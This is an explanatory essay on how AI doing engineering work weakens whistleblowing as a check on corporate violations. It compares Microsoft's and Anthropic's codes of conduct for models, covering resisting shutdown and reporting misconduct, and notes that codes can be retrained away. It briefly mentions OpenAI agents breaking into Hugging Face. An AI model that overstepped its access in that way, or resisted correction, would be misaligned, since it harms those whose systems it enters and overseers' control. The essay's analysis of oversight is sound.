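An engineer's duty to refuse orders and report violations matters less if AI does more of her work. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. People still decide what to build, but a secret project may soon need far fewer people. If each person who knew about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, reducing their number from 287 to 30 would lower the chance of at least one report from 94% to 26%.

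Baker and colleagues expect that some people will remain involved, such as managers and data centre maintenance staff. They also suggest that governments could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could train a model not to do this, but whoever did the training would be another person who might disclose the violation.

Companies already write codes of conduct for their models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft asked for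 public comments over six weeks and would then use the code in training.

In its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has or could develop some kind of moral status, whereas Microsoft states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea of rights for models. Whether a model may report its own developer matters more for oversight. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic lets Claude refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it tells Claude to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, at least for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough. The precaution is reasonable, since a model that wrongly accused people could do a lot of harm, but it means Claude can't replace an engineer as an informant.

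Nobody outside either company enforces these codes. Each company writes its own code, trains its model on it and decides whether the model has complied. OpenAI has published a similar document since 2024, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

Copies of a model are also less independent of each other than human colleagues are. If ten engineers each have a 5% chance of reporting a failed test and decide independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will report it. Ten copies of one model, given the same instructions and information, will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that any of them reports it may stay close to 5%.

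A model that follows Microsoft's rule against resisting correction would accept retraining that removed the rest of the code. A manager who wanted help with a violation could therefore have the model retrained first, and the engineer ordered to retrain it would have to refuse instead.
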